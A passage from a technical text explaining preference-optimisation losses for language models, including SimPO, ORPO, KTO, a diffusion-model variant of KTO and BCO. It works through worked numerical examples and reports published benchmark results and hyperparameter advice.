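Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using 64,000 human comparisons of other models' summaries. Its win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, rose from 45 per cent to 83, compared with 52 for further supervised training on the preferred summaries alone. The summaries kept getting longer as training went on, but this stopped when the researchers trained on the model's own samples, ranked by the ranking model. The win rate then reached 86 per cent,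 though this may be too high because the same ranking model chose the training pairs and judged the results. Human raters, who provided a more independent test, preferred these summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66 per cent of the time, although the two were similar once the researchers controlled for length.

### SimPO and average log-probability

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, keep DPO's logistic curve but replace the implied reward with β times the average log-probability per token:

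L_SimPO = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is a target gap between the two rewards. The SimPO paper recommends a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. This β is much larger than DPO's because it multiplies a per-token average, and it no longer controls the penalty for moving away from a reference model.

For the bread answers, the policy's averages are −38/20 = −1.9 for A and −45/30 = −1.5 for B. With β = 2, the rewards are −3.8 and −3.0, so A is 0.8 behind. Subtracting a γ of 1 gives −1.8, and the loss is −log σ(−1.8) = 1.95. DPO's margin for the same policy is +0.5, with A ahead. SimPO differs from DPO in two ways, and the order reverses only when both apply:

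| | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | A ahead by 7 | B ahead by 0.4 (SimPO) |
| Policy minus reference | A ahead by 5 (DPO) | A ahead by 0.2 |

The reference model already gave B a higher average log-probability per token than A, at −1.4 against −2.0. Training has narrowed that gap from 0.6 to 0.4. DPO's loss rewards this improvement over the reference model, while SimPO's depends only on the current model's averages.

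Meng and colleagues argue that average log-probability is the better measure because it is close to what guides generation. After they trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, almost half the training pairs with a positive DPO margin had a lower average log-probability for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) repeats this argument for SimPO. The argument is good for beam search, which often ranks candidate texts by their averages, but weaker for ordinary sampling, where the total log-probability determines how often an exact answer appears. The policy in the example is about 1,100 times as likely to write A as B (e⁷ ≈ 1,100), even though SimPO gives A the lower score.

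The stronger reason for averaging is that using the total log-probability as the reward would put long preferred answers at a disadvantage, and training would have to inflate the probability of long texts to overcome it. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, a Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions judged by GPT-4 Turbo, fell from 21.5 per cent to 11.9 per cent, and its output became long and repetitive. Setting γ to zero instead lowered the win rate to 16.8 per cent. A large γ also did harm, and raising it lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers. The logistic loss keeps falling after the difference in rewards passes γ, so, unlike with IPO's target, a unanimous preference still has no finite optimum.

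SimPO has no explicit anchor. It cut training time by about 20 per cent and peak memory by about 10 per cent compared with a standard DPO implementation, although DPO can match the memory reduction by running the reference model separately beforehand. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the policy still stayed fairly close to its starting point, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. They accept that a policy could reach a low loss while its text degenerates. SimPO is therefore best suited to broad data with answers of varying length. With a narrow dataset, only the training settings limit how far the policy moves on other prompts.

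### ORPO's odds ratio

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine preference training with supervised fine-tuning in one stage. They had noticed that supervised training on preferred answers alone also made the dispreferred ones more likely, presumably because the two share a topic and a style. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a penalty for this:

L_ORPO = E[−log P(y_w) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l))]

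P(y) is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and odds(y) is P(y)/(1 − P(y)). For the bread answers, P is 0.150 for A and 0.223 for B. The log odds are −1.74 and −1.25, so the difference is −0.49 and the preference term is 0.97. With λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, the total loss is 1.9 + 0.097, or about 2.0, and the supervised term of 1.9 makes up 95 per cent of it.

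Using odds instead of plain probabilities makes little difference here, since the log probability ratio would be −0.40. The difference is larger when the model is confident. If P were 0.9 for one answer and 0.8 for the other, the log probability ratio would be 0.12 and the log odds ratio 0.81. A modest difference in probability is then enough to satisfy the penalty, and Hong and colleagues argue that this prevents training from suppressing the dispreferred answers too strongly.

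ORPO needs neither a reference model nor a separate supervised stage, so it is convenient when starting from a pretrained model. Its supervised term also raises the probability of the preferred answer itself, whereas DPO, IPO and SimPO constrain only the difference between the two answers' scores. (DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and NCA address the same weakness in other ways.) But the supervised term trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, so the model will learn to write poor answers if the preferred ones are poor, even if they are better than the rejected ones.

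The quality of ORPO's answers relative to DPO's rose with model size. A reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's 42 per cent of the time at 125 million parameters, 49 per cent at 350 million and 71 per cent at 1.3 billion. Hong and colleagues also sampled several answers per prompt from two larger models and found the answers more alike after ORPO than after DPO.

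### A comparison on the same data

Meng and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with each of these losses and tuned the settings for each one. The "Base" models learned from existing UltraFeedback pairs. For the "Instruct" models, the researchers sampled five new answers per prompt from the starting model and paired the best with the worst, as scored by another model. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, after a correction for length:

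| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, but the comparison comes from the paper that introduced SimPO, and the lead varies with the test. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, the lead falls to 1.2 points for Llama 3 Instruct. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, the two losses score almost the same.

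IPO's scores are more surprising, because it trails DPO in every column even though these datasets have one verdict per pair, the case IPO was meant to handle. Short training at a low learning rate probably already keeps DPO's margins from growing too large, so IPO's safeguard adds little. ORPO may be at a disadvantage here because its main convenience is skipping supervised training, which all the models had already been through.

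### Rankings of more than two answers

Developers with several answers to each prompt often keep only the best and the worst, which discards the rest of the ranking. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, instead train on the choice of one answer from the whole set. In the version closest to DPO, the chance of choosing an answer is the exponential of its implied reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the candidates. If a third bread answer had an implied reward of 0, next to A's 0.2 and B's −0.3, the chance of choosing A would be 0.41 and the loss 0.89. For a top-k ranking, the loss becomes the Plackett-Luce loss, stopped after k places. Tang and Feng also derive losses from a Mallows model, which assumes that raters' rankings scatter around a central order and uses the answers' positions in that order. They report consistent gains over competing methods on three models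 of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Graded verdicts, the subject of *Beyond Binary Preferences*, also record how strong a preference is, which a ranking does not. Comparisons that run in a cycle can't be put in a ranking, but a developer can still train on them with DPO or IPO by treating each one as a separate pair.

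## Training on single labelled answers with KTO

Chat product logs typically contain one answer per prompt, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. DPO cannot train on these logs because it needs the reward of a second answer to the same prompt to cancel the unknown term β log Z(x). KTO instead compares each answer's log-ratio with a reference point, using a function based on prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses.

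### The value function and the loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, describes how people choose between uncertain outcomes. Its value function converts an outcome z, such as a sum of money, into the value a person places on it relative to a reference point z₀:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀

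From experiments with gambles, Tversky and Kahneman estimated median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. With the reference point at zero, a gain of $100 then has a value of 57.5 and a gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, which is less than twice as much because of diminishing sensitivity. A loss of $100 has a value of −129.5, which is further from zero than the value of an equal gain because of loss aversion. Someone with these values would accept a coin flip that loses $100 on tails only if it paid at least $251 on heads. This calculation ignores the theory's separate adjustment for how people perceive probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues also leave that adjustment out of KTO, because users never see the full range of answers a model might have given.

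In KTO the outcome is an answer's log-ratio, in nats. The power curve is numerically unstable in training, and it is easy to see why: its slope is infinite at the reference point, and at the first step every answer sits exactly there, with a log-ratio of zero and a z₀ of zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore replace it with the sigmoid, which also flattens out in both directions. Written with the implied reward r_θ, which already includes β, the value of an answer is

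v(x, y) = λ_D σ(r_θ(x, y) − βz₀) if the answer is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U σ(βz₀ − r_θ(x, y)) if it is undesirable

and the loss is

L_KTO = E[λ_y − v(x, y)]

Here λ_y stands for λ_D or λ_U, according to the label, and its only purpose outside v is to keep the loss from going negative. Both weights are 1 by default. Suppose that the bread answers arrive as separate records, a thumbs-up for A and a thumbs-down for B, and that β is 0.1 and z₀ is 1 nat:

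| | A (thumbs-up) | B (thumbs-down) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | +2 | −3 |
| Distance from z₀ in the right direction | 1 nat | 4 nats |
| Distance multiplied by β | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value | 0.525 | 0.599 |
| Loss | 0.475 | 0.401 |

At the first step every example has a loss of 0.5, so a different starting value with the default weights suggests a bug.

KTO takes from prospect theory a reference point and a curve that flattens on both sides of it, but the link is looser than the name implies. With both weights at 1, KTO has no loss aversion. The weights also depend on the label, whereas in the theory λ depends on which side of the reference point the outcome falls. A thumbs-up answer whose log-ratio is below z₀ is a loss in Kahneman and Tversky's sense, yet KTO weights it by λ_D. Ethayarajh and colleagues reason that the two schemes coincide by the end of training, when desirable answers should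 be above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. They also accept that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider class that they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A HALO multiplies an answer's log-ratio by a normalising factor, subtracts the average of the same quantity over some distribution of reference answers, and applies a non-decreasing function to the difference. The loss is the average of the results over the dataset, each multiplied by a nonzero coefficient, plus a constant. Apart from the log-ratios, only the distribution of reference answers may depend on the policy or the reference model. DPO is a HALO whose function is log σ and whose only reference answer is the dispreferred one, and the clipped loss used in PPO is also a HALO. When the policy and the reference model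 are identical, every log-ratio is zero, so a HALO has the same value whichever model is used. SLiC is not a HALO because it uses plain log-probabilities, so its value varies with the model. SimPO and ORPO are excluded for the same reason: their values also vary. The definition does not require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity, so a loss can be a HALO without resembling human judgement very closely.

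To test whether being a HALO matters, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models from 2023, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using two HALOs and two other losses. The HALOs did at least as well as the other losses at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Because the four losses differ in many ways, the comparison can't establish that being a HALO caused the difference. The more useful result came from one of the HALOs, a simplified PPO that gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every dispreferred answer −1. It matched DPO on every model except the largest, which suggested that labelling each answer good or bad might be enough for training.

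### Estimating the reference point

In KTO's derivation, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model for the given prompt. This is the average log-ratio of the answers the policy would write, so an answer counts as a gain if training has raised its likelihood more than it has raised the likelihood of the policy's typical answer. Computing this average would require generating several new answers to every prompt at every step, the slow part of reinforcement learning that direct losses were meant to avoid.

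Ethayarajh and colleagues instead reuse the answers already in the batch. They match each prompt x_i with an answer y_j that belongs to a different prompt and average the log-ratios of these m mismatched pairs:

ẑ₀ = max(0, (1/m) Σ log(π_θ(y_j|x_i)/π_ref(y_j|x_i))), with i ≠ j

All the examples in the batch share the same estimate. In a batch of four, KTO might pair the question about stale bread with an answer about changing a tyre. If the four mismatched log-ratios are +3, −2, +4 and −1, their average is 1, the value in the example above. If they are −3, −2, +1 and −4, the average is −2, so KTO clamps the estimate to 0. Unlike a true KL divergence, this average can be negative, because the policy did not write the answers. The clamp at zero is one of the differences between KTO and BCO.

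KTO's estimate of its reference point is biased. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by arguing that people's expectations also lean too heavily on whatever they have recently judged. This defence is strained because the estimate pairs each prompt with an answer to a different prompt, which the person asking would not have seen. A better defence is that the estimate needs no new text, only an extra pass through each model.

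Training treats ẑ₀ as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. It sets where each example sits on the sigmoid. If z₀ rose from 1 to 10 while the two bread answers kept their log-ratios, A's loss would rise to 0.690 and B's would fall to 0.214. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this makes the policy learn what is specifically good about an answer, because a blunt increase in likelihood would also raise z₀ and bring no progress. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because each update still raises the log-probability of a desirable answer by whatever change in the weights does so most readily. A blunt change affects z₀ only after the update, and the new z₀ then alters how much each example counts.

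The estimate also makes KTO sensitive to how the developer divides the data into batches. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for KTO in the open-source training library TRL, recommends at least 4 examples per step and an effective batch of 16 to 128. A large effective batch built from very small steps does not help, because each step uses its own poor estimate of z₀. TRL averages the estimate across processors before clamping it. The result appears in the training log, and if it stays at zero, the clamp is binding and KTO is effectively running without a reference point.

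### Which examples count

The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), so for a single example the gradient of the loss is

∇ℓ = ∓ λ_y β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) ∇log π_θ(y|x), where u = r_θ(x, y) − βz₀

with a minus sign for a desirable answer and a plus sign for an undesirable one. Gradient descent raises the log-probability of the first and lowers that of the second. DPO takes the logarithm of the sigmoid, which removes one of the two factors and leaves 1 − σ. These are the weights for a thumbs-up answer at β = 0.1, next to those that a logarithmic loss would give with the same reference point:

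| Log-ratio minus z₀ | KTO loss | KTO weight | Weight under a logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 nats | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −20 nats | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| +20 nats | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| +50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Both losses give little weight to answers far above the reference point, but only KTO also gives little weight to those far below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues state as a proposition that an example's contribution to the KTO gradient tends to zero as its implied reward, measured from the reference point, tends to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. The two bread answers are near the middle of the curve, with weights of 0.249 and 0.240.

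KTO gives less weight to answers whose log-ratios are far from the reference point, which helps when labels are wrong. If a user gives answer B a thumbs-up by accident, correct labels on similar answers will push B's log-ratio down, and the mistaken label will count for less and less. Under a logarithmic loss it would count for more and more. But KTO will also neglect a correct label on an answer that the policy finds hard to learn, because the loss treats the two cases identically. This risks underfitting, for which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. With a lower β, the weight falls more slowly with distance from the reference point. At β = 0.1 an answer 50 nats away has 3 per cent of the weight of an answer at the reference point, whereas at β = 0.01 it has 94 per cent.

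Length also matters, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. The bread answers have moved by 0.1 nats per token. At the same rate, a 500-token answer would have moved by 50 nats and would have almost no weight. KTO can therefore treat an example as very easy or very hard just because it is long. The definition of a HALO allows a correction for length, but standard KTO doesn't use one.

The weight is the same whichever label an answer has, and this determines what happens when users disagree. If a share q of the labels on an answer are thumbs-up, the net upward push is proportional to

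λ_D q − λ_U (1 − q)

With equal weights, KTO raises any answer that more than half the users like and lowers any answer that fewer than half like. Random errors that flip 20 per cent of the labels shrink this push to 60 per cent of its size but do not reverse it. The push continues at every finite log-ratio, so KTO keeps raising an answer with 60 per cent approval, though more slowly than one with 100 per cent. A logarithmic loss would instead stop where σ(u) equals the approval rate q. DPO lacks a finite optimum only when verdicts are unanimous, whereas KTO lacks one at every approval rate except the one at which the pushes cancel. The number of training steps and the learning rate therefore affect the final policy.

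### What the theorems establish

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theorems to explain why KTO can perform well even on data converted from comparisons. They have since revised the wording and proofs, and the current theorems are weaker than the originals.

According to one theorem, rewards that differ only by h(x), an amount that is the same for every answer to a prompt, lead to the same optimal policy and the same Bradley-Terry preferences. They can still imply different human values if the value function is logistic and z₀ stays fixed. For example, adding 5 nats to the bread answers' rewards would raise A's value from 0.525 to 0.646. A reward can therefore fit the comparisons perfectly without identifying how much people value the answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4.

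The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that z₀ stays fixed. If z₀ were recalculated as an average of the shifted rewards, it would also rise by 5 and the values would not change. A trained policy couldn't make the shift in any case, because its probabilities have to sum to one. The theorem is true, but we can infer little from it about the policies that the two losses produce.

The other theorem is about contradictory preferences. Suppose that a proportion p of raters, more than half, prefer answer a to answer b, and the rest prefer b. If

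p^(1/β) · π_ref(a|x) < (1 − p)^(1/β) · π_ref(b|x)

then the optimal DPO policy gives b, the minority's choice, the higher probability. A KTO update raises the likelihood of a relative to b, provided that λ_D = λ_U. The KTO half of the proof assumes that a and b are the only possible answers.

To test the DPO half, take p = 0.6, β = 0.5, and reference probabilities of 0.1 for a and 0.4 for b. The left side of the condition is 0.6² × 0.1 = 0.036 and the right side is 0.4² × 0.4 = 0.064, so the condition holds. The reference model's odds of a against b are 0.25. DPO's optimum multiplies these odds by (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, which gives 0.5625. As a result, b gets 64 per cent of the pair's combined probability, although 60 per cent of raters prefer a.

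This is arguably what a KL anchor is meant to do. The reference model gave *b* 80 per cent of the pair's probability, and DPO cut that to 64 per cent. A developer who sets β at 0.5 chooses to keep the policy close to the reference model unless the evidence is strong, and a three-to-two split is weak evidence. RLHF with the corresponding reward has the same optimum. At the more usual β of 0.1, the multiplier would be 58 instead of 2.25, and *a*'s share would be 94 per cent.

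The theorem also compares unlike things, since it describes where DPO's policy ends up but only which way KTO's updates move the policy. DPO's first update favours a too. If a and b are the only answers, so that the reference probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, DPO's initial push on their log odds is twice as large as KTO's. DPO's updates eventually stop, but KTO's continue because their sign stays the same however far the policy has moved. An earlier version of the theorem stated that the optimal KTO policy always produces a. Always producing a would be reasonable if 40 per cent of the raters were careless, but much less so if they wanted something different. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

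Starting from the same behaviour, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) argue in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that KTO lacks statistical consistency because, like DPO, it assumes a model of human preferences that may be wrong. In their sense, a method is consistent if the policy is guaranteed to converge, as the data grows, on the distribution of answers that annotators label as good. In the two-answer case, suppose the reference model writes a 20 per cent of the time and b 80 per cent of the time, and users approve of 60 per cent of the a's and 40 per cent of the b's. Then 73 per cent of the approved answers are b. A consistent method would give b that share, while KTO would keep moving towards a. The objection is therefore decisive only for a developer who wants to reproduce the approved answers in proportion, and it matters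 less to one who wants the answer with the highest approval rate.

Takahashi and colleagues instead propose a loss that stops raising an answer's probability once the policy makes it 1/α times as likely as the reference model does, where α is the share of the reference model's answers that are good. With α at 0.1, the limit is 2.3 nats, which bread answer A, at 2 nats, has nearly reached. The method needs α to be the same for every prompt, which is unlikely in a dataset that mixes easy and difficult questions.

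### Removing parts of the loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues checked their design by changing one part of the loss at a time. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, for one pass over UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and AlpacaEval 2. All scores are percentages:

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
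|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| No reference point (z₀ = 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| Concave value (log σ) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| Risk-neutral value (a straight line) | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |

Making the value function linear harms performance most. Every example then keeps the same weight throughout training, which could also make a model degenerate under the unweighted version of DPO. A concave value function, which uses a logarithmic loss, lowers scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. This drop is the paper's best evidence that neglecting very hard examples can help, at least on UltraFeedback, where an AI judge supplied the labels and some are surely wrong.

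Dropping z₀ lowers the scores by 4.0 and 3.6 points, but the evidence for this effect is weaker. Every GSM8K score that Ethayarajh and colleagues report for this experiment is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit a sample of 200 questions. The standard error of each score would then be about 3.5 points, so a drop of 4.0 could easily be chance. TRL has a loss called "apo_zero_unpaired" that, in Hugging Face's code, has the same formula as KTO with z₀ set to zero. It avoids the extra passes through the two models, and Hugging Face recommend it when the desirable answers are better than those the model would write by default.

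On TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, however, standard KTO lowered the model's score from 36.3 to 31.2, while a version trained on only one answer from each pair scored 37.7. These results come from a single small model that is now three years old, so the order of the versions is a better guide than the size of the gaps.

### Choosing β, the learning rate and the weights

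In the same set-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues varied β with λ_D at 1, and then λ_D with β at 0.1:

| Setting | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| β = 0.1, λ_D = 1 (default) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| β = 0.5 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

A β of 0.1 is a sensible place to start. At that value, Hugging Face advise a learning rate of no more than 1e-6 for most models, and a lower one if β is lower. They advise staying between 5e-7 and 5e-6 even for small datasets, and making more passes through the data instead. A lower β probably calls for smaller steps because it widens the curve, which lets the policy move further before the examples' weights fade. A lower β also scales down the gradient, but optimisers such as AdamW rescale gradients, which largely cancels that effect.

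The weights λ_D and λ_U matter most when one label is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 4/3

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. One weight stays at 1 and the developer raises the other. With 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 13.3. (The paper gives the upper limit as 10.33 in one place, which is a slip.) Hugging Face give the same range.

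With λ_D at 10 and λ_U at 1, the net push on an answer is upward if more than one in eleven of its labels are thumbs-up. One in eleven is the average rate in this dataset, so KTO raises answers that are better than average. With equal weights, it would raise only answers that a majority approved, and nearly all the training would push answers down. With weights that offset the imbalance in this way, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama 7B after discarding 90 per cent of the desirable examples, and the model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data.

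The range came from experiments, and its upper end doesn't suit every dataset. A ratio of 4/3 worked best on data drawn from three sets of mostly human feedback, but a ratio of 1 was better on UltraFeedback. In the table above, where the two labels are equally common, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 lowers the BIG-Bench Hard score by 7.2 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1, which gives the undesirable examples the larger total weight, if the aim is to prevent toxic output and the "desirable" examples are merely the less toxic of two bad answers.

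Some developers have only desirable or only undesirable examples. With desirable examples alone and a β of 0.01, KTO gave much the same results as supervised fine-tuning on those examples, so its added complexity is hard to justify. Hugging Face notes that some users have trained successfully on rejected answers alone, and advises a conservative learning rate in that case. This caution makes sense because a loss that only lowers the probability of rejected answers does not determine which other answers become more likely.

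### KTO for diffusion language models

Everything so far assumes that a developer can compute an answer's log-probability by adding up its tokens' log-probabilities from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start from a sequence of masked positions and fill them in over several rounds, many at a time, which makes the exact log-probability of an answer intractable. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to these models under the name ELBO-KTO.

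The evidence lower bound (ELBO) never exceeds the true log-probability and can be estimated by random sampling. The procedure masks a random number of the answer's tokens, has the model predict them, adds up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens and scales the total up to the answer's full length. If 5 of 20 tokens are masked and their log-probabilities sum to −9, the estimate is −9 × 20/5 = −36. If a second draw masks 10 tokens and their sum is −21, the estimate is −42, and the two average −39. Jindal and colleagues estimate the ELBO for both the policy and the reference model and use the difference in place of the log-ratio. They apply the same random masks to both models so that much of the sampling error cancels. Some bias may remain, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a bound on the log-ratio.

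They also replace z₀ with the average of the estimated log-ratios in the batch, each computed for an answer with its own prompt, because mismatched pairs would require further rounds of sampling. They do not clamp this average at zero or pass gradients through it. For a batch of only the two bread answers, the average would be −0.5, so each answer would be 2.5 nats from it in the right direction and have a loss of 0.438. Jindal and colleagues prove that, among reference points shared by a whole batch, this one minimises the average variance that random masking adds to the centred scores.

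One study trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, separately on a mixed set of about 13,500 labelled examples and on UltraFeedback. On test prompts held out from each dataset, GPT-4o mini preferred the new model's answers to the original's 65.9 per cent of the time for the mixed set and 62.3 per cent for UltraFeedback, with ties split equally. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the figures were 63.8 and 62.2 per cent. Both judges are OpenAI models and could share a bias, and there was no human evaluation. The model trained on UltraFeedback scored 82.8 per cent on the maths benchmark GSM8K, up from 79.5 per cent, and its scores on other benchmarks changed by less than a point.

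The reference point mattered more here than it had for Zephyr. Removing it lowered the win rate on the mixed set by 5.3 to 9.3 points, depending on β and the learning rate. Jindal and colleagues also removed part of the data from one class at a time, adjusting λ_D and λ_U so that both classes kept the same total weight. Removing desirable examples hurt performance much more than removing undesirable ones. For a developer with few thumbs-up labels, raising λ_D is therefore only a partial substitute for collecting more of them.

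## Training on single labelled answers with BCO

KTO gives little weight to answers whose log-ratios are far from its reference point, and the reference point can never fall below zero. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) uses the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down records but changes both features. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) treat the policy as a classifier that predicts which label an answer received, and prove that the classifier's loss is always greater than DPO's. The April 2024 version also corrects for good and bad labels that come from different prompts, but the June 2025 revision, published at the ACL conference, omits this correction.

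### Cross-entropy as an upper bound

Logistic classification predicts a yes-or-no label from a number called the logit. The predicted chance of a yes is the sigmoid of the logit. In BCO the logit is the implied reward, so bread answer A, with a reward of 0.2, has a predicted 55 per cent chance of a thumbs-up, and answer B, at −0.3, has 43 per cent. The usual loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. For one good answer y_w and one bad answer y_l to the same prompt, this comes to

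L_BCE = −log σ(r_θ(x, y_w)) − log σ(−r_θ(x, y_l))

The two terms are 0.598 and 0.554 for the bread answers, a total of 1.1525. DPO's loss for the same pair is 0.474.

To see why cross-entropy is always the larger of the two, write a for the good answer's reward and b for minus the bad answer's reward, so that a + b is the margin m. Since −log σ(t) equals log(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

L_BCE = log((1 + e⁻ᵃ)(1 + e⁻ᵇ)) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ + e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ)

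L_DPO = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The first logarithm contains two extra terms, both positive, so it is larger for every pair and therefore on average. Each term of the cross-entropy depends on only one answer, so a developer can average over the good and bad answers separately, without knowing which belong together, provided both sets come from the same distribution of prompts.

The bound is a weak guarantee for most of training. At the first step every reward is zero, so cross-entropy is 1.386 and DPO's loss is 0.693, a gap of log 2. Cross-entropy must fall below 0.693 before the bound guarantees any improvement in DPO's loss. At a cross-entropy of 1.1525, the bound alone allows a DPO loss well above its starting value.

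A loss and its upper bound also need not have the same minimiser. If raters split three to one on a pair, cross-entropy on the resulting labels is lowest at a margin of 2.20, while the DPO loss is lowest at 1.10. In the 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues concede that their method minimises an upper bound on the DPO loss, not the loss itself.

The BCO paper originally offered the bound as an explanation of why training on binary labels works, to complement the explanation behind KTO. However, the bound doesn't extend to KTO's own loss. With the default weights, KTO's loss for one good and one bad answer never exceeds 2, whereas DPO's loss has no upper limit and is 5.007 at a margin of −5.

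### Deriving the shift

Suppose that training lowers the log-probabilities of both bread answers by 30 nats. With β = 0.1, their rewards fall by 3, to −2.8 and −3.3. The margin is still 0.5, so DPO's loss does not change, but cross-entropy more than doubles because the classifier now predicts a thumbs-down for both answers. BCO prevents this by subtracting a shift, δ, from every reward:

L_BCO = −E_good[log σ(r_θ(x, y) − δ)] − E_bad[log σ(δ − r_θ(x, y))]

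| Loss | Rewards 0.2 and −0.3 | Rewards −2.8 and −3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Cross-entropy without a shift | 1.1525 | 2.895 |
| Cross-entropy with a shift | 1.1519 (δ = −0.05) | 1.1519 (δ = −3.05) |

The shift cancels out of the margin, so the bound holds for any δ. The best δ for a pair is the one that makes the two extra terms as small as possible:

e^(−(r_w − δ)) + e^(r_l − δ)

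Here r_w and r_l are the rewards of the good and bad answers. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero makes the two terms equal, which requires δ − r_w = r_l − δ, and therefore

δ = (r_w + r_l)/2

(The proof in the 2024 version drops a minus sign but reaches the same answer.) With δ at the midpoint, the losses compare as follows:

| Margin | DPO loss | Shifted cross-entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
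| 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 1.152 | 0.678 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.158 | 0.151 |

Jung and colleagues observe that the bound tightens as training proceeds. The difference between the losses does shrink, but their ratio grows from 2 at the start to about 23 at a margin of 5.

The gradient gives a better reason to expect BCO to behave like DPO. If δ is at a pair's midpoint and training treats it as a constant, the gradient for the pair is

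−β σ(−m/2) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x))

This is DPO's gradient with a weight of σ(−m/2) in place of σ(−m). The two methods then push the policy in the same direction, with a weight of 0.438 for BCO and 0.378 for DPO on the bread pair. BCO's weight falls more slowly as the margin grows. At a margin of 5 it is 0.076, about eleven times DPO's, so BCO keeps widening margins that DPO has almost stopped widening.

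The midpoint for each prompt can't be computed from unpaired data, so Jung and colleagues use one δ for the whole dataset, halfway between the mean reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones. This δ minimises the average of the extra terms exactly if the rewards in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, and approximately otherwise.

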